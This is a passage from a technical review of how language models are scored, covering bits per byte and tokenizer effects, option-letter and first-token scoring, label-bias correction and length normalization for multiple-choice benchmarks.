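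Ryan Cotterell and colleagues avoided this in 2018 by dividing every language's total by the length of an English translation. But Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) point out that comparing parallel sentences still assumes that sentences with the same meaning contain the same amount of information, as measured by these metrics. This isn't necessarily true. When a language has more ways to phrase a thought, any one phrasing is less probable, as with paraphrases within a single language.

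### Untrained models do not tie

Schaeffer and Koyejo accept that bits per byte gives equal scores to equal predictions. Their objection starts with models that have learned nothing. An untrained model with a vocabulary of V tokens gives each of them a probability of about 1/V. Every token then costs log₂ V bits, whatever the text, and

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens, but each token needs more bits to encode. If the metric were neutral between tokenizers, these two effects would cancel and all untrained models would score the same.

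A larger vocabulary raises an untrained model's bits per token and lowers the number of tokens, but the two effects don't cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained a byte-pair tokenizer on 10 gigabytes of English web text and counted the tokens in another gigabyte at every vocabulary size from 256 to 1,048,576. With a vocabulary of 256, one token for each possible byte, an untrained model scores 8 bits per byte. The score falls to 3.24 at a vocabulary of 24,114, then rises to 3.93 at the largest size. Between those last two sizes, bits per token rise by 37%, from 14.6 to 20, but the number of tokens falls by only 12%.

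The best vocabulary size for an untrained model varies widely with the text and the tokenization method:

| Text and tokenizer | Best vocabulary size | Bits per byte there | Bits per byte at the largest size tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, byte-pair | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| Program code, byte-pair | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| French, byte-pair | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Hindi, byte-pair | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
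| Russian, byte-pair | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese, byte-pair | none found up to 1,048,576 | – | 3.21 |
| English, SuperBPE | about 34 million | 2.04 | 2.04 |

Before any model training, a released SuperBPE tokenizer with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has a large advantage on English, 0.88 bits per byte, over a released ordinary tokenizer of the same size.

The advantage comes from what the tokenizer has learned. Byte-pair encoding gives common strings such as " the" their own token, so even a model that samples tokens uniformly at random generates " the" far more often than " xqj". By contrast, a tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of k bytes learns nothing from data. Its vocabulary has 256ᵏ entries, so each token takes 8k bits under the untrained model. With 1/k tokens per byte, the model scores exactly 8 bits per byte for every k.

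The uniform model is a good approximation of a real network before training. For µP, a common method of setting the initial weights of large networks, Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate an excess of 0.0045 bits per token over the uniform model in one example, out of a total of 15 bits. The test can't show how much of the head start is left after training. Trained models score far below every number in the table. In one set of about a hundred models with roughly a billion parameters, the worst scored 0.84 bits per byte on text held back from training. A difference of 0.88 between two untrained models therefore proves that the metric isn't neutral, but it can't be used to estimate the bias when comparing trained models.

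### No metric has all three properties

A natural reaction would be to look for a better metric. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that none can have all of these properties:

- **Only the truth scores best.** With the tokenizer fixed, a model that matches the true distribution of texts gets a better expected score than any model that doesn't.
- **Same predictions, same score.** Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers cut it.
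- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokenizer.

The proof takes two tokenizers, 1 and 2, whose untrained models predict different distributions over texts.

1. Imagine a world where texts really do follow the distribution that untrained model 1 predicts.
2. Build a model that uses tokenizer 1 but gives every text the probability that untrained model 2 gives it. This is possible because tokenizer 1 can represent any text.
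3. Untrained model 1 matches the truth and the copy doesn't. If only the truth scores best, untrained model 1 beats the copy.
4. The copy and untrained model 2 make the same predictions. If the same predictions get the same score, untrained model 1 also beats untrained model 2.
5. The two untrained models therefore don't tie.

Bits per byte gives models with identical predictions the same score, and on average it scores the true distribution better than any wrong one. However, untrained models with different tokenizers can get different scores. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score from the model's score makes untrained models tie, but then two models with identical predictions can get different scores. Per-token loss has both problems. A metric could avoid both only by ignoring some differences between predictions, so a wrong distribution could score as well as the true one.

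The theorem requires untrained models to tie on every possible distribution of texts, and it assumes that some model can copy any set of predictions, which a network of limited size may be unable to do. These conditions hardly weaken the theorem, since the English measurements already show a failure on ordinary text. The many publications that call bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic" are right if they mean, as Gao's post does, that the same predictions get the same score, but wrong if they mean that the tokenizer gives no model an advantage. A tokenizer trained on English contains information about English, and whether a model should score better for that depends on what the researcher wants to compare.

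### Format, decision and rendering

A researcher may care less about the whole text than about whether the model picks the right answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer in bits, −log₂ P(answer text | question), into three terms:

- **Format:** −log₂ of the probability that the response is one of the offered options at all.
- **Decision:** −log₂ of the probability that it is the correct option, given that it is one of them.
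- **Rendering:** −log₂ of the probability of this exact wording, given that the model chose the correct option.

In the earlier example of option-letter scoring, the correct answer " B" had a probability of 0.55 and the four letters together had 0.78. The format term is −log₂ 0.78 = 0.36 bits. The decision term is −log₂(0.55 / 0.78) = 0.50 bits. The rendering term is zero because each option is a single string. The three terms add up to 0.86 bits, or 0.43 bits per byte for the two bytes of " B".

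Suppose a second model gives each letter half as much probability and gives the rest to other tokens. Its format term is one bit higher and its decision term is the same. It scores 0.93 bits per byte instead of 0.43, yet it picks B with the same margin over the other letters. Accuracy depends only on the options' relative probabilities, which the format term doesn't affect.

The rendering term matters when many texts count as the same answer. A model might solve a math problem correctly 90% of the time and spread that probability evenly over 1,000 ways of writing the solution. The wording alone then adds about 10 bits to the loss on any one reference solution. Any metric that is optimized only by the true distribution over exact texts must include this term, because it has to distinguish between models that assign the same probability to each final answer but differ in how they word it.

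The untrained models are an extreme case. The correct answers on MMLU average 44 bytes. With a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the size that minimizes the total number of bits, each answer takes about 135 bits, 95.5 for the format and 40.0 for the decision. Guessing evenly among four options would take only 2 bits for the decision. The untrained model takes 40 because each additional token makes an option about 39,000 times less probable, so nearly all the probability goes to the option with the fewest tokens. Enlarging the vocabulary to about a million adds 27.8 bits, 20.0 of them in the format term, while accuracy stays at chance throughout. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the format term also accounts for most of the difference between tokenizers in trained models.

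### Dividing by how common each token is

Some researchers have tried a different remedy, the unigram-normalized loss. Jihyeon Roh and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, and Chaofan Tao and colleagues used it in 2024 to predict the best vocabulary size for a model. It divides each token's probability by u(t), the token's overall frequency:

unigram-normalized loss = −(1 / tokens) × Σ log [ p(t | preceding tokens) / u(t) ]

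The unigram-normalized loss compares a token's probability with and without its context, much as PMI normalization compares an answer's probability with and without the question. The loss was meant to treat common and rare tokens fairly whatever the vocabulary.

Schaeffer and Koyejo rewrite the formula to show that the tokenizer is still in it:

unigram-normalized loss = (bytes / tokens) × (model's bits per byte − unigram model's bits per byte)

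The unigram model predicts each token from its frequency alone. The two models in the earlier example both need 0.7 bits per byte, with tokens that average 4 and 5 bytes. If their unigram models need 2.4 and 2.2 bits per byte, the losses are 4 × (0.7 − 2.4) = −6.8 and 5 × (0.7 − 2.2) = −7.5. The second model looks better, although both predict the text equally well.

Tao and colleagues supported the metric by reporting a correlation of 0.989 between it and bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo recovered the 56 data points from the published figure and found that they came from models with 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters. Large models do better than small ones on both metrics, which is enough to produce a high correlation. But the metric is meant to compare vocabularies at one model size. Within single sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48, and after Schaeffer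 and Koyejo subtracted each size's average, it was 0.057 overall.

The metrics also lead to different choices of vocabulary size. At every model size, bits per character was lowest with the largest vocabulary in the experiment, 96,256 tokens. The unigram-normalized loss was lowest with a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

Tao and colleagues also trained a model with a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens, the size their formula predicted to be best. It scored 0.6 points higher on average over seven benchmarks than a model with 32,000. This is weak support for the formula, since they trained only one model of each kind and the formula predicts almost no difference between the two. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a units error in the code that fitted the formula. With the actual token counts, the predicted optimum falls to about 20,000, and the formula predicts that 32,000 tokens is slightly better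 than 35,000.

### What bits per byte measures correctly

Bits per byte measures how many bits a tokenizer and a model together need to encode each byte of a text. That may be the right quantity for choosing between two finished systems. Biderman and colleagues designed the Harness on the principle that a model and its tokenizer are a single system, so any advantage from the tokenizer counts as part of the system's performance.

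Bits per byte is also safe for comparing models that share a tokenizer, for example to decide which training data works best. Any advantage from the tokenizer is the same for all of them, and per-token perplexity would rank them in the same order. This is a better reason to fix the vocabulary, as Magnusson and colleagues advise, than the small amount of probability on non-canonical tokenizations.

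When models use different tokenizers, part of the gap between their scores may come from the tokenizers, so a lower score doesn't show that the network itself learned more. It also doesn't show that the model will do better on tasks. Among trained models with different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and benchmark scores on the same text. Tomasz Limisiewicz, whose work they criticize, replied that researchers should measure bits per byte on text held back from the training data, where it is "a good early signal", though an imperfect one. Schaeffer and Koyejo answered that the direction of such a correlation can change with the choice of text, so the correlation may reflect something other than how well the model predicts the benchmark.

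They also conjecture that compression and the ability to tell right continuations from wrong ones coincide only for models close to the true distribution of text. The mathematics supports the easy half of this, because a model that matched the true distribution exactly would have the shortest expected code and would also pick the right option as often as possible. A model further from the true distribution can save bits on format and wording without picking the right option any more often. It is an open question how close today's best models are to the true distribution, and the models in these experiments, with around a billion parameters, are too small to settle it.

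## Experiments on reading the answer letter

Several teams have measured how much the choice of token affects option-letter scoring. They kept the model and the questions fixed and changed only how they read the chosen letter.

### The space after "Answer:"

If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the evaluator compares the probabilities of the tokens " A" through " D". If it ends with a space after the colon, the evaluator compares those of "A" through "D". *Mind the Gap* (2025) lists published studies that follow each convention and notes that Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation software, is inconsistent across datasets. It reports results under both conventions for 15 models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters.

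On MMLU's 14,042 test questions, every model scored higher with the spaced letter. The gains ranged from 0.11 points for Mistral 7B v0.3 to 2.46 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant. The table shows six of the models, with all numbers in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, "B" | Accuracy, " B" | Calibration error, "B" | Calibration error, " B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
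| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranks first and Qwen 2.5 72B second when the space is in the prompt, but the order reverses when the space is part of the letter's token.

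The last two columns give the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence here means the chosen letter's share of the total probability on the option letters. The evaluator sorts the questions into ten bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (questions in bin / all questions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.80. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.50 and its accuracy is 0.55. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The spaced letter lowered ECE for 12 of the 15 models, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was one of the exceptions.

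GPT-Neo's result is a reason for caution about the smallest gains. With either reading, the model scores below the 25% expected from guessing, yet its gain of 0.74 points is statistically significant. The space probably changed which letters the model tends to choose, and the new choices happened to fit the answer key slightly better, without revealing any extra knowledge. The same effect could account for a few tenths of a point in other models, but hardly for two points.

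Some gains on the five other datasets were much larger. Gemma 3 4B rose from 37.3% to 46.9% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description. In the full results of *Mind the Gap*, the largest gain was 11.7 points, by Qwen 2.5 72B, which rose from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The paper's text places this gain on HellaSwag, but the full results show a gain of 1.3 points there. The strongest models gained less than half a point on ARC-Easy, where they get about 98% of the questions right.

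The likely reason for the advantage is that a trailing space in the prompt forces a split that was rare in training. But there is also an argument for the other reading. The option list usually contains the unspaced "B", and a model may find it easier to repeat a token than to match it to a different one, which is why OLMES adds a space before each label. An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU tested all four combinations:

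| | Evaluator reads "B" | Evaluator reads " B" |
|---|---|---|
| List contains "B" | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| List contains " B" | 61.89% | 63.25% |

The spaced answer is better in both rows. Matching the list to the answer is slightly worse in both columns, by 0.4 and 0.7 points. This is weak evidence against matching, since it comes from one model and one dataset, but it suggests that the form of the answer token matters more than matching.

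Numeric labels serve as a control because Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and "1", so the model receives the same tokens wherever the evaluator puts the space. Accuracy was 62.21% with either placement. Digits therefore remove the ambiguity, but accuracy was still higher with the spaced letters.

The effect persisted in most other variations with this model. It was 1.9 points with five worked examples in the prompt and 4.3 points on a Chinese version of MMLU. Shuffling the answer options changed accuracy by about one point, less than the space did. When the model reasoned step by step before giving the letter, the gain shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the answer.

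### First tokens and written answers

Ending the prompt with "Answer:" makes a letter the natural next token. A chatbot that starts its own reply may begin with something else, and the letter with the highest first-token probability may differ from the one it eventually gives.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this in February 2024 with six instruction-tuned models. They used MMLU and 414 opinion questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, and shuffled the options ten times. For each question they recorded the letter with the highest probability as the first token. Then they let the model write its reply and had a trained classifier determine which option it chose. On the opinion questions, the two readings disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat, while the 70-billion-parameter version had a rate as low as 13.3%. On MMLU, the written answers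 were more accurate for every model:

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Readings disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

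These models are long out of date, and their disagreement rates say little about current ones. The causes are more general.

A model may begin its reply with a conversational phrase instead of the answer letter. If it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.98 as the first token, the letters share at most the remaining 0.02, and small differences there decide the recorded answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found two other openings that come before the letter. Llama 2 always started its reply with a token for a lone space, and Gemma 7B usually started by repeating "Answer:". They therefore also read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the results slightly more stable when they altered the questions, but still less stable than the models' written answers, so reading the wrong position explains only part of the instability.

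Refusals are another cause. Llama 2 7B Chat declined to answer about half of the opinion questions and refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios". The option letters still have probabilities when a model is about to refuse, so first-token scoring records a choice.

A third cause is copying from an example in the prompt. One prompt illustrated the required format with a made-up question whose answer was "C". With this prompt, the first-token reading of Llama 2 70B Chat was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced "C" in the example with "A/B/C", both the first-token readings and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

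Written answers were also more consistent when the options were reordered. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured the entropy of a model's answers over repeated shuffles, which is zero if the model always picks the same option. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the entropy was 1.04 bits with first tokens and 0.68 with written answers. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which usually begins its answer with the letter, it was 0.52 with both methods.

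### What happens with newer models

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of them newer, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Four people read 1,000 replies and noted which option each one chose. The table shows how well other methods agreed with these readers, measured by Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Pattern matching searches the reply for phrases such as "The answer is", and xFinder-Llama is a language model trained to extract answers.

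| How the model answered | Letter probabilities | Pattern matching | xFinder-Llama | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | – | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| In a fixed format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| After five examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

The mismatch therefore remains, but mostly when the model can answer in any format. When the prompt requires a fixed format, letter probabilities predict the model's written answer fairly well.

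Average accuracy hides much of the disagreement. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, models that answered freely scored 58.3% by letter probabilities and 59.7% by xFinder. The two methods can score this closely and still choose different options on many questions, so similar averages aren't enough for an evaluator who wants to know which questions a model gets wrong or which opinion it expresses.

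One study suggests that the first token of a free reply has become a less reliable place to look for a model's answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examined how models begin their solutions to math problems, usually with words like "First", "Let" or "To". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth choice 0.000013. It solved 87.7% of the problems when it began with the most likely token and 85.4% when forced to begin with the twentieth, so the first token's probability was a very poor guide to whether the answer would be right.

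Further training seems to strengthen this preference. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opening, while the base model spread it more widely. Kim and No also saw the top opening's probability rise steadily during reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers to problems. They didn't test multiple-choice questions, so their results don't measure a mismatch rate. But if the same preference holds for exam questions, the answer letters will have very little probability at the start of a free reply.

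Instruction tuning can also raise the total probability on the answer options when the prompt leaves no room for an opening phrase. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models unfinished sentences about someone drawing a marble from a bag, to complete with one of two colors. The base version of Gemma 2 27B put 54% of its probability on the two colors, and the instruction-tuned version put almost 100%. Adding up the probability on all the options is an easy check that evaluators can make on any question. Lovering and colleagues regard a total of 30% as too low to interpret and start to trust the options' relative probabilities when the total is above about 75%.

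### Mistakes in extracting written answers

Scoring a written reply requires identifying which option it chose, and simple methods do this badly. On replies to opinion questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that string matching identified the chosen option only 55% of the time. A Mistral 7B model was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four. After training on 1,000 hand-labeled replies, it reached 99%, and training on just 80 gave 96%.

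Written accuracy also depends on details of the procedure. *My Answer is C* reports 41.0% for Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU and *Look at the Text* reports 43.1%, although both report a first-token accuracy of 34.9%. Even closely related set-ups from overlapping teams can therefore differ by about two points.

When pattern matching fails, it usually finds no answer. Molfese and colleagues report that it missed the answer in 5.5% of free replies on MMLU-Redux and 8.2% of replies with step-by-step reasoning. Trained extractors rarely fail this way, but they do extract answers from replies that have no valid one. In one reply, a model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then answered Africa. The human readers counted such contradictory replies as having no valid answer. Of 1,000 replies constructed to contain such a contradiction, xFinder-Llama flagged 1.9%, and a smaller version based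 on Qwen flagged 0.6%.

Extractors sometimes answer the question themselves. Molfese and colleagues gave them replies that didn't settle on any option. With one such prompt on MMLU-Redux, xFinder-Llama assigned an option in 58.9% of cases, and 68.2% of those options were correct. If an extractor does this with real replies, the tested model gets credit for the extractor's knowledge. These prompts were designed to cause the error, so the rates on ordinary replies are surely lower.

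### Which reading is the model's answer

*Mind the Gap* recommends the spaced letter because it gives higher accuracy and better calibration. This is a reasonable argument for knowledge tests. A model is unlikely to gain several points by luck over thousands of questions, so the more accurate reading probably detects knowledge that the other misses. The argument doesn't work for opinion questions, which have no correct answers.

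Wang, Ma and colleagues prefer the written answer because it is what users see. It is the right standard for predicting what a model will tell people, but it also changes with the instruction and the sampling method. The two readings can both be accurate, as in the moral scenarios. Llama 2 7B Chat scored zero there for its written replies, which correctly reflects that it wouldn't answer. Its letter probabilities may just as correctly reflect which option it would have chosen if it had to.

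None of these experiments independently measures a model's beliefs. They can show that two readings disagree and that one is more accurate or more stable, but a reading could be stable because it is consistently biased. The human readers in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* don't provide an independent measure either, because they judged only the content of the text.

### The pull towards "A"

Models also prefer some labels regardless of the answers attached to them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and asked each question with the answers in many different orders. They define a model's A-bias as

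A-bias = (average probability of "A" over the orders) − 1 / (number of options)

If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when "A" stands for "male" and 0.8 when "A" stands for "female", the average is 0.85 and the A-bias is 0.35. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

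Because "A" always came first in this test, it could not separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position. In a second experiment, on base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and positions separately and found both preferences on most questions. The position preference weakened more in larger models, while the letter preference remained common at every size.

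Models may favor the label "A" because it is also a common first word in English sentences. One experiment tested this by replacing the label "B" with "I", which starts sentences even more often. Small models then preferred "I" to "A". This supports the idea that a label gets some of its probability from the ordinary word that shares its token. In the mold question, for example, a model about to write "A breathing mask" begins with the same token as a model choosing option A.

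When the options were labeled with less common letters of similar frequency, such as R, S, N and L, the models showed a significant letter preference on somewhat fewer questions, but their preference for certain positions grew considerably. They apparently relied more on the order of the options when they had no familiar letter to favor. These biases also matter for studies of models' opinions, because base models' answers were nearly uniform after averaging over all orders of the options.

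Many models in 2026 still prefer one answer word. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions, such as whether an event that is probable is also possible. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "Yes" is right and questions where "No" is right, and used the lower accuracy as its score, so a model that always says "Yes" scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 beat random guessing. Unlike option letters, "Yes" and "No" have meanings, so this bias may have different causes from the bias towards "A".

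### Correcting for label bias

An evaluator can estimate how much a model favors each label and subtract that preference. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, do this in three steps:

1. Choose about 100 questions whose correct answers are evenly divided among the labels.
2. Average the log-probability of each label over these questions.
3. Subtract each label's average from its log-probability on every other question, and choose the label with the highest result.

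Suppose the averages are −0.9 for "A" and −1.5 for "B". On a question where "A" scores −1.0 and "B" scores −1.2, the corrected scores are −0.1 and +0.3, and the answer changes from A to B.

They tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured bias as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model picks each label and how often that label is correct. If a model picks A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each, on a test where each label is correct 25% of the time, its bias is ½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.15. The table gives results for the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

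| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes/no reading questions) | 59.0% | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.009 |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 49.2% | 59.1% | 0.331 | 0.117 |
| MMLU, science and math | 52.1% | 52.3% | 0.146 | 0.038 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5% | 51.8% | 0.125 | 0.064 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7% | 69.4% | 0.038 | 0.078 |

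The claim in the abstract of *RBCorr* that the method "effectively eliminates bias" is fair for bAbI, but about a third of the bias remains on MultiNLI, and the bias rises on MMLU social science. MMLU social science had little bias to correct, and an average over 100 questions is probably too noisy to reduce it further. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changes, so label bias seems to reduce the total number of correct answers only slightly for this model and benchmark.

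An older method, contextual calibration, estimates the preference from a question with no content, such as "N/A". It did worse on MMLU, lowering this model's accuracy in social science by 14 points. A model's preference on an empty question evidently differs from its preference on real ones.

Corrections also rarely transfer. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers to another model or another prompt format succeeded, as did 22% of transfers to another dataset. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the preference again for each combination of model, prompt format and dataset. The method requires some questions with known answers, so it can't be used for opinion surveys.

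Correcting the first token doesn't help if the model then writes a different answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues applied another method, PriDe, which separates a model's preference for a label from its preference for the answer. The first tokens and written answers of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B disagreed on more than half of the questions. For these models, the written answers were still less biased and more accurate than the corrected first tokens.

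### Other remedies

Evaluators can avoid choosing between " B" and "B" by adding their probabilities. Suppose " A" has 0.35 and "A" has 0.05, while " B" has 0.30 and "B" has 0.20. Reading only the spaced letters gives A, but the totals are 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, so the sum gives B. Bhatt and Ivanova add the two spellings of each label, and Lovering and colleagues also add capitalized forms, such as " Red" for " red". Both teams use the sum as their standard reading, so their main results don't show how much it helps. Summing can't undo the effect of a trailing space in the prompt, because that space is part of the model's input.

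Shuffling the options and averaging the results cancels a preference for a position or label, but it requires running each question several times and doesn't remove other effects of format. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about images, rotating the options to control for order. It used 48 formats, which varied the label symbols (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the separators between options. On one dataset, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV from second-to-last place to first.

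Rosenthal and colleagues attribute part of this to the tokenizer. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the plain token "A" never appears in the list, and the models that use them were often less accurate with such formats. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always kept the label separate, had the smallest variation in accuracy in the main comparison. The models in this experiment wrote out their choice, so tokenization can affect written answers too. Accuracy also varied with the format in newer commercial models, and GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on one dataset.

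Another remedy is to begin the model's reply for it, so that the next token has to be a letter. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) study this as a way to improve first-token predictions. *Mind the Gap* does it for instruction-tuned models, starting their reply with "Answer:" after telling them to use that format. This prevents a friendly opening or a written refusal from coming first, but it also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. Requiring a strict format in a written reply has the same drawback. In the science and math subjects of MMLU-Redux, the models Molfese and colleagues tested averaged 43.6% when they had to answer in a fixed format, 46.1% when they could answer freely and 47.2% when the prompt asked them to reason first.

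## Experiments on scoring full answer texts

Scoring the full answer text avoids most of the problems with letter labels because the prompt contains no labels. But full answers can differ in length and in how common their wording is, and both affect their log-probability. To measure these effects, researchers keep the model, questions and answers fixed, compute several kinds of score, and compare which answers score highest under each.

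### Short answers and long answers

A common reason for dividing by length is that the raw sum of log-probabilities favours short answers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark with three options per question, does so to keep a model from picking an answer like "(0,0)" just because it is short.

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, tested scoring with and without length normalization on several multiple-choice benchmarks. Normalization often over-corrected for the bias toward short answers and favored long ones.

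Suppose two equally plausible answers have 2 and 6 tokens. Each token lowers an answer's log-probability by 1, and starting the answer lowers it by another 3 because the first word or two settle what the answer is about.

| Score | 2-token answer | 6-token answer | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −5 | −9 | Short |
| Per token | −2.5 | −1.5 | Long |
| Raw sum plus 1 per token | −3 | −3 | Neither |

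Division would be fair only if an answer's log-probability were proportional to its length, and the fixed starting cost prevents that.

In practice, neither rule is always more accurate. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) scored the same answers in several ways with the largest GPT-3 model. The table shows seven of its nine datasets with free-text answers. In the "No question" column, the model chose the answer with the highest log-probability after a neutral prompt that did not include the question.

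| Dataset | Guessing | No question | Raw sum | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 50% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
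| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |

The per-token score beat the raw sum on six of the nine datasets and lost on the other three. Dividing by the number of tokens added almost 20 points on HellaSwag but subtracted 6.5 on ARC-Easy.

The unit used to measure answer length also matters. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of fine-tuning very small models, found that per-character scores often beat per-token scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but models that had learned to output answer labels often did better with per-token scores.

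### Bayesian accuracy

Oostermeijer proposes a rule called Bayesian accuracy, which computes the posterior probability of each answer under an explicit prior over answer length. It needs no extra pass through the model. The following simplified version, with a prior chosen for illustration, shows how such a rule can work:

1. Assume that one of the listed answers is correct.
2. Give each answer a prior weight w(n) that depends only on its number of tokens, n.
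3. Multiply the weight by the model's probability for the answer, and divide by the total over all the listed answers:

   posterior(aᵢ) = w(nᵢ) P(aᵢ | q) / Σ w(nⱼ) P(aⱼ | q)

4. Take logarithms. The total is the same for every answer, so the ranking depends only on L + log w(n), where L is the raw sum.
5. Choose w(n) = exp(λn). The score becomes L + λn, which gives back a constant amount λ for every token.

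With λ = 0, the score is the raw sum. In the made-up example, it gives the short answer a posterior probability of 98%, although the two answers are equally plausible. With λ = 1, each answer gets 50%. An evaluator could estimate λ by plotting the scores of many answers against their lengths and measuring the slope of the best-fit line.

This prior assumes that length carries no information about which answer is right. That's false for an exam whose writers added careful qualifications to the correct answers and kept the wrong ones brief. The prior also assumes that each token lowers an answer's log-probability by about the same amount wherever it appears.

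The second assumption limits the rule to "linear" length effects, the kind that Oostermeijer's method removes. Suppose each token after the tenth lowers the raw sum by only 0.5, because the end of a long answer is easy to predict. A 30-token answer then has a raw sum of −(3 + 10 + 10) = −23. Adding 1 per token raises it to +7, far above the −3 of the two shorter answers, so a correction that is exact for short answers strongly favors very long ones.

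Oostermeijer found consistently less length bias with Bayesian accuracy than with either older rule, across benchmarks and different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that the method reduces length bias as intended, but it doesn't show that accuracy rises too, since a rule without length bias can still pick wrong answers.

### Several wordings share one probability

Differences in wording cause errors even among answers of equal length. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model would be more likely to write "Bathtub" or "A bathtub". Those wordings take up probability that might otherwise go to "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "Puddle" can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition.

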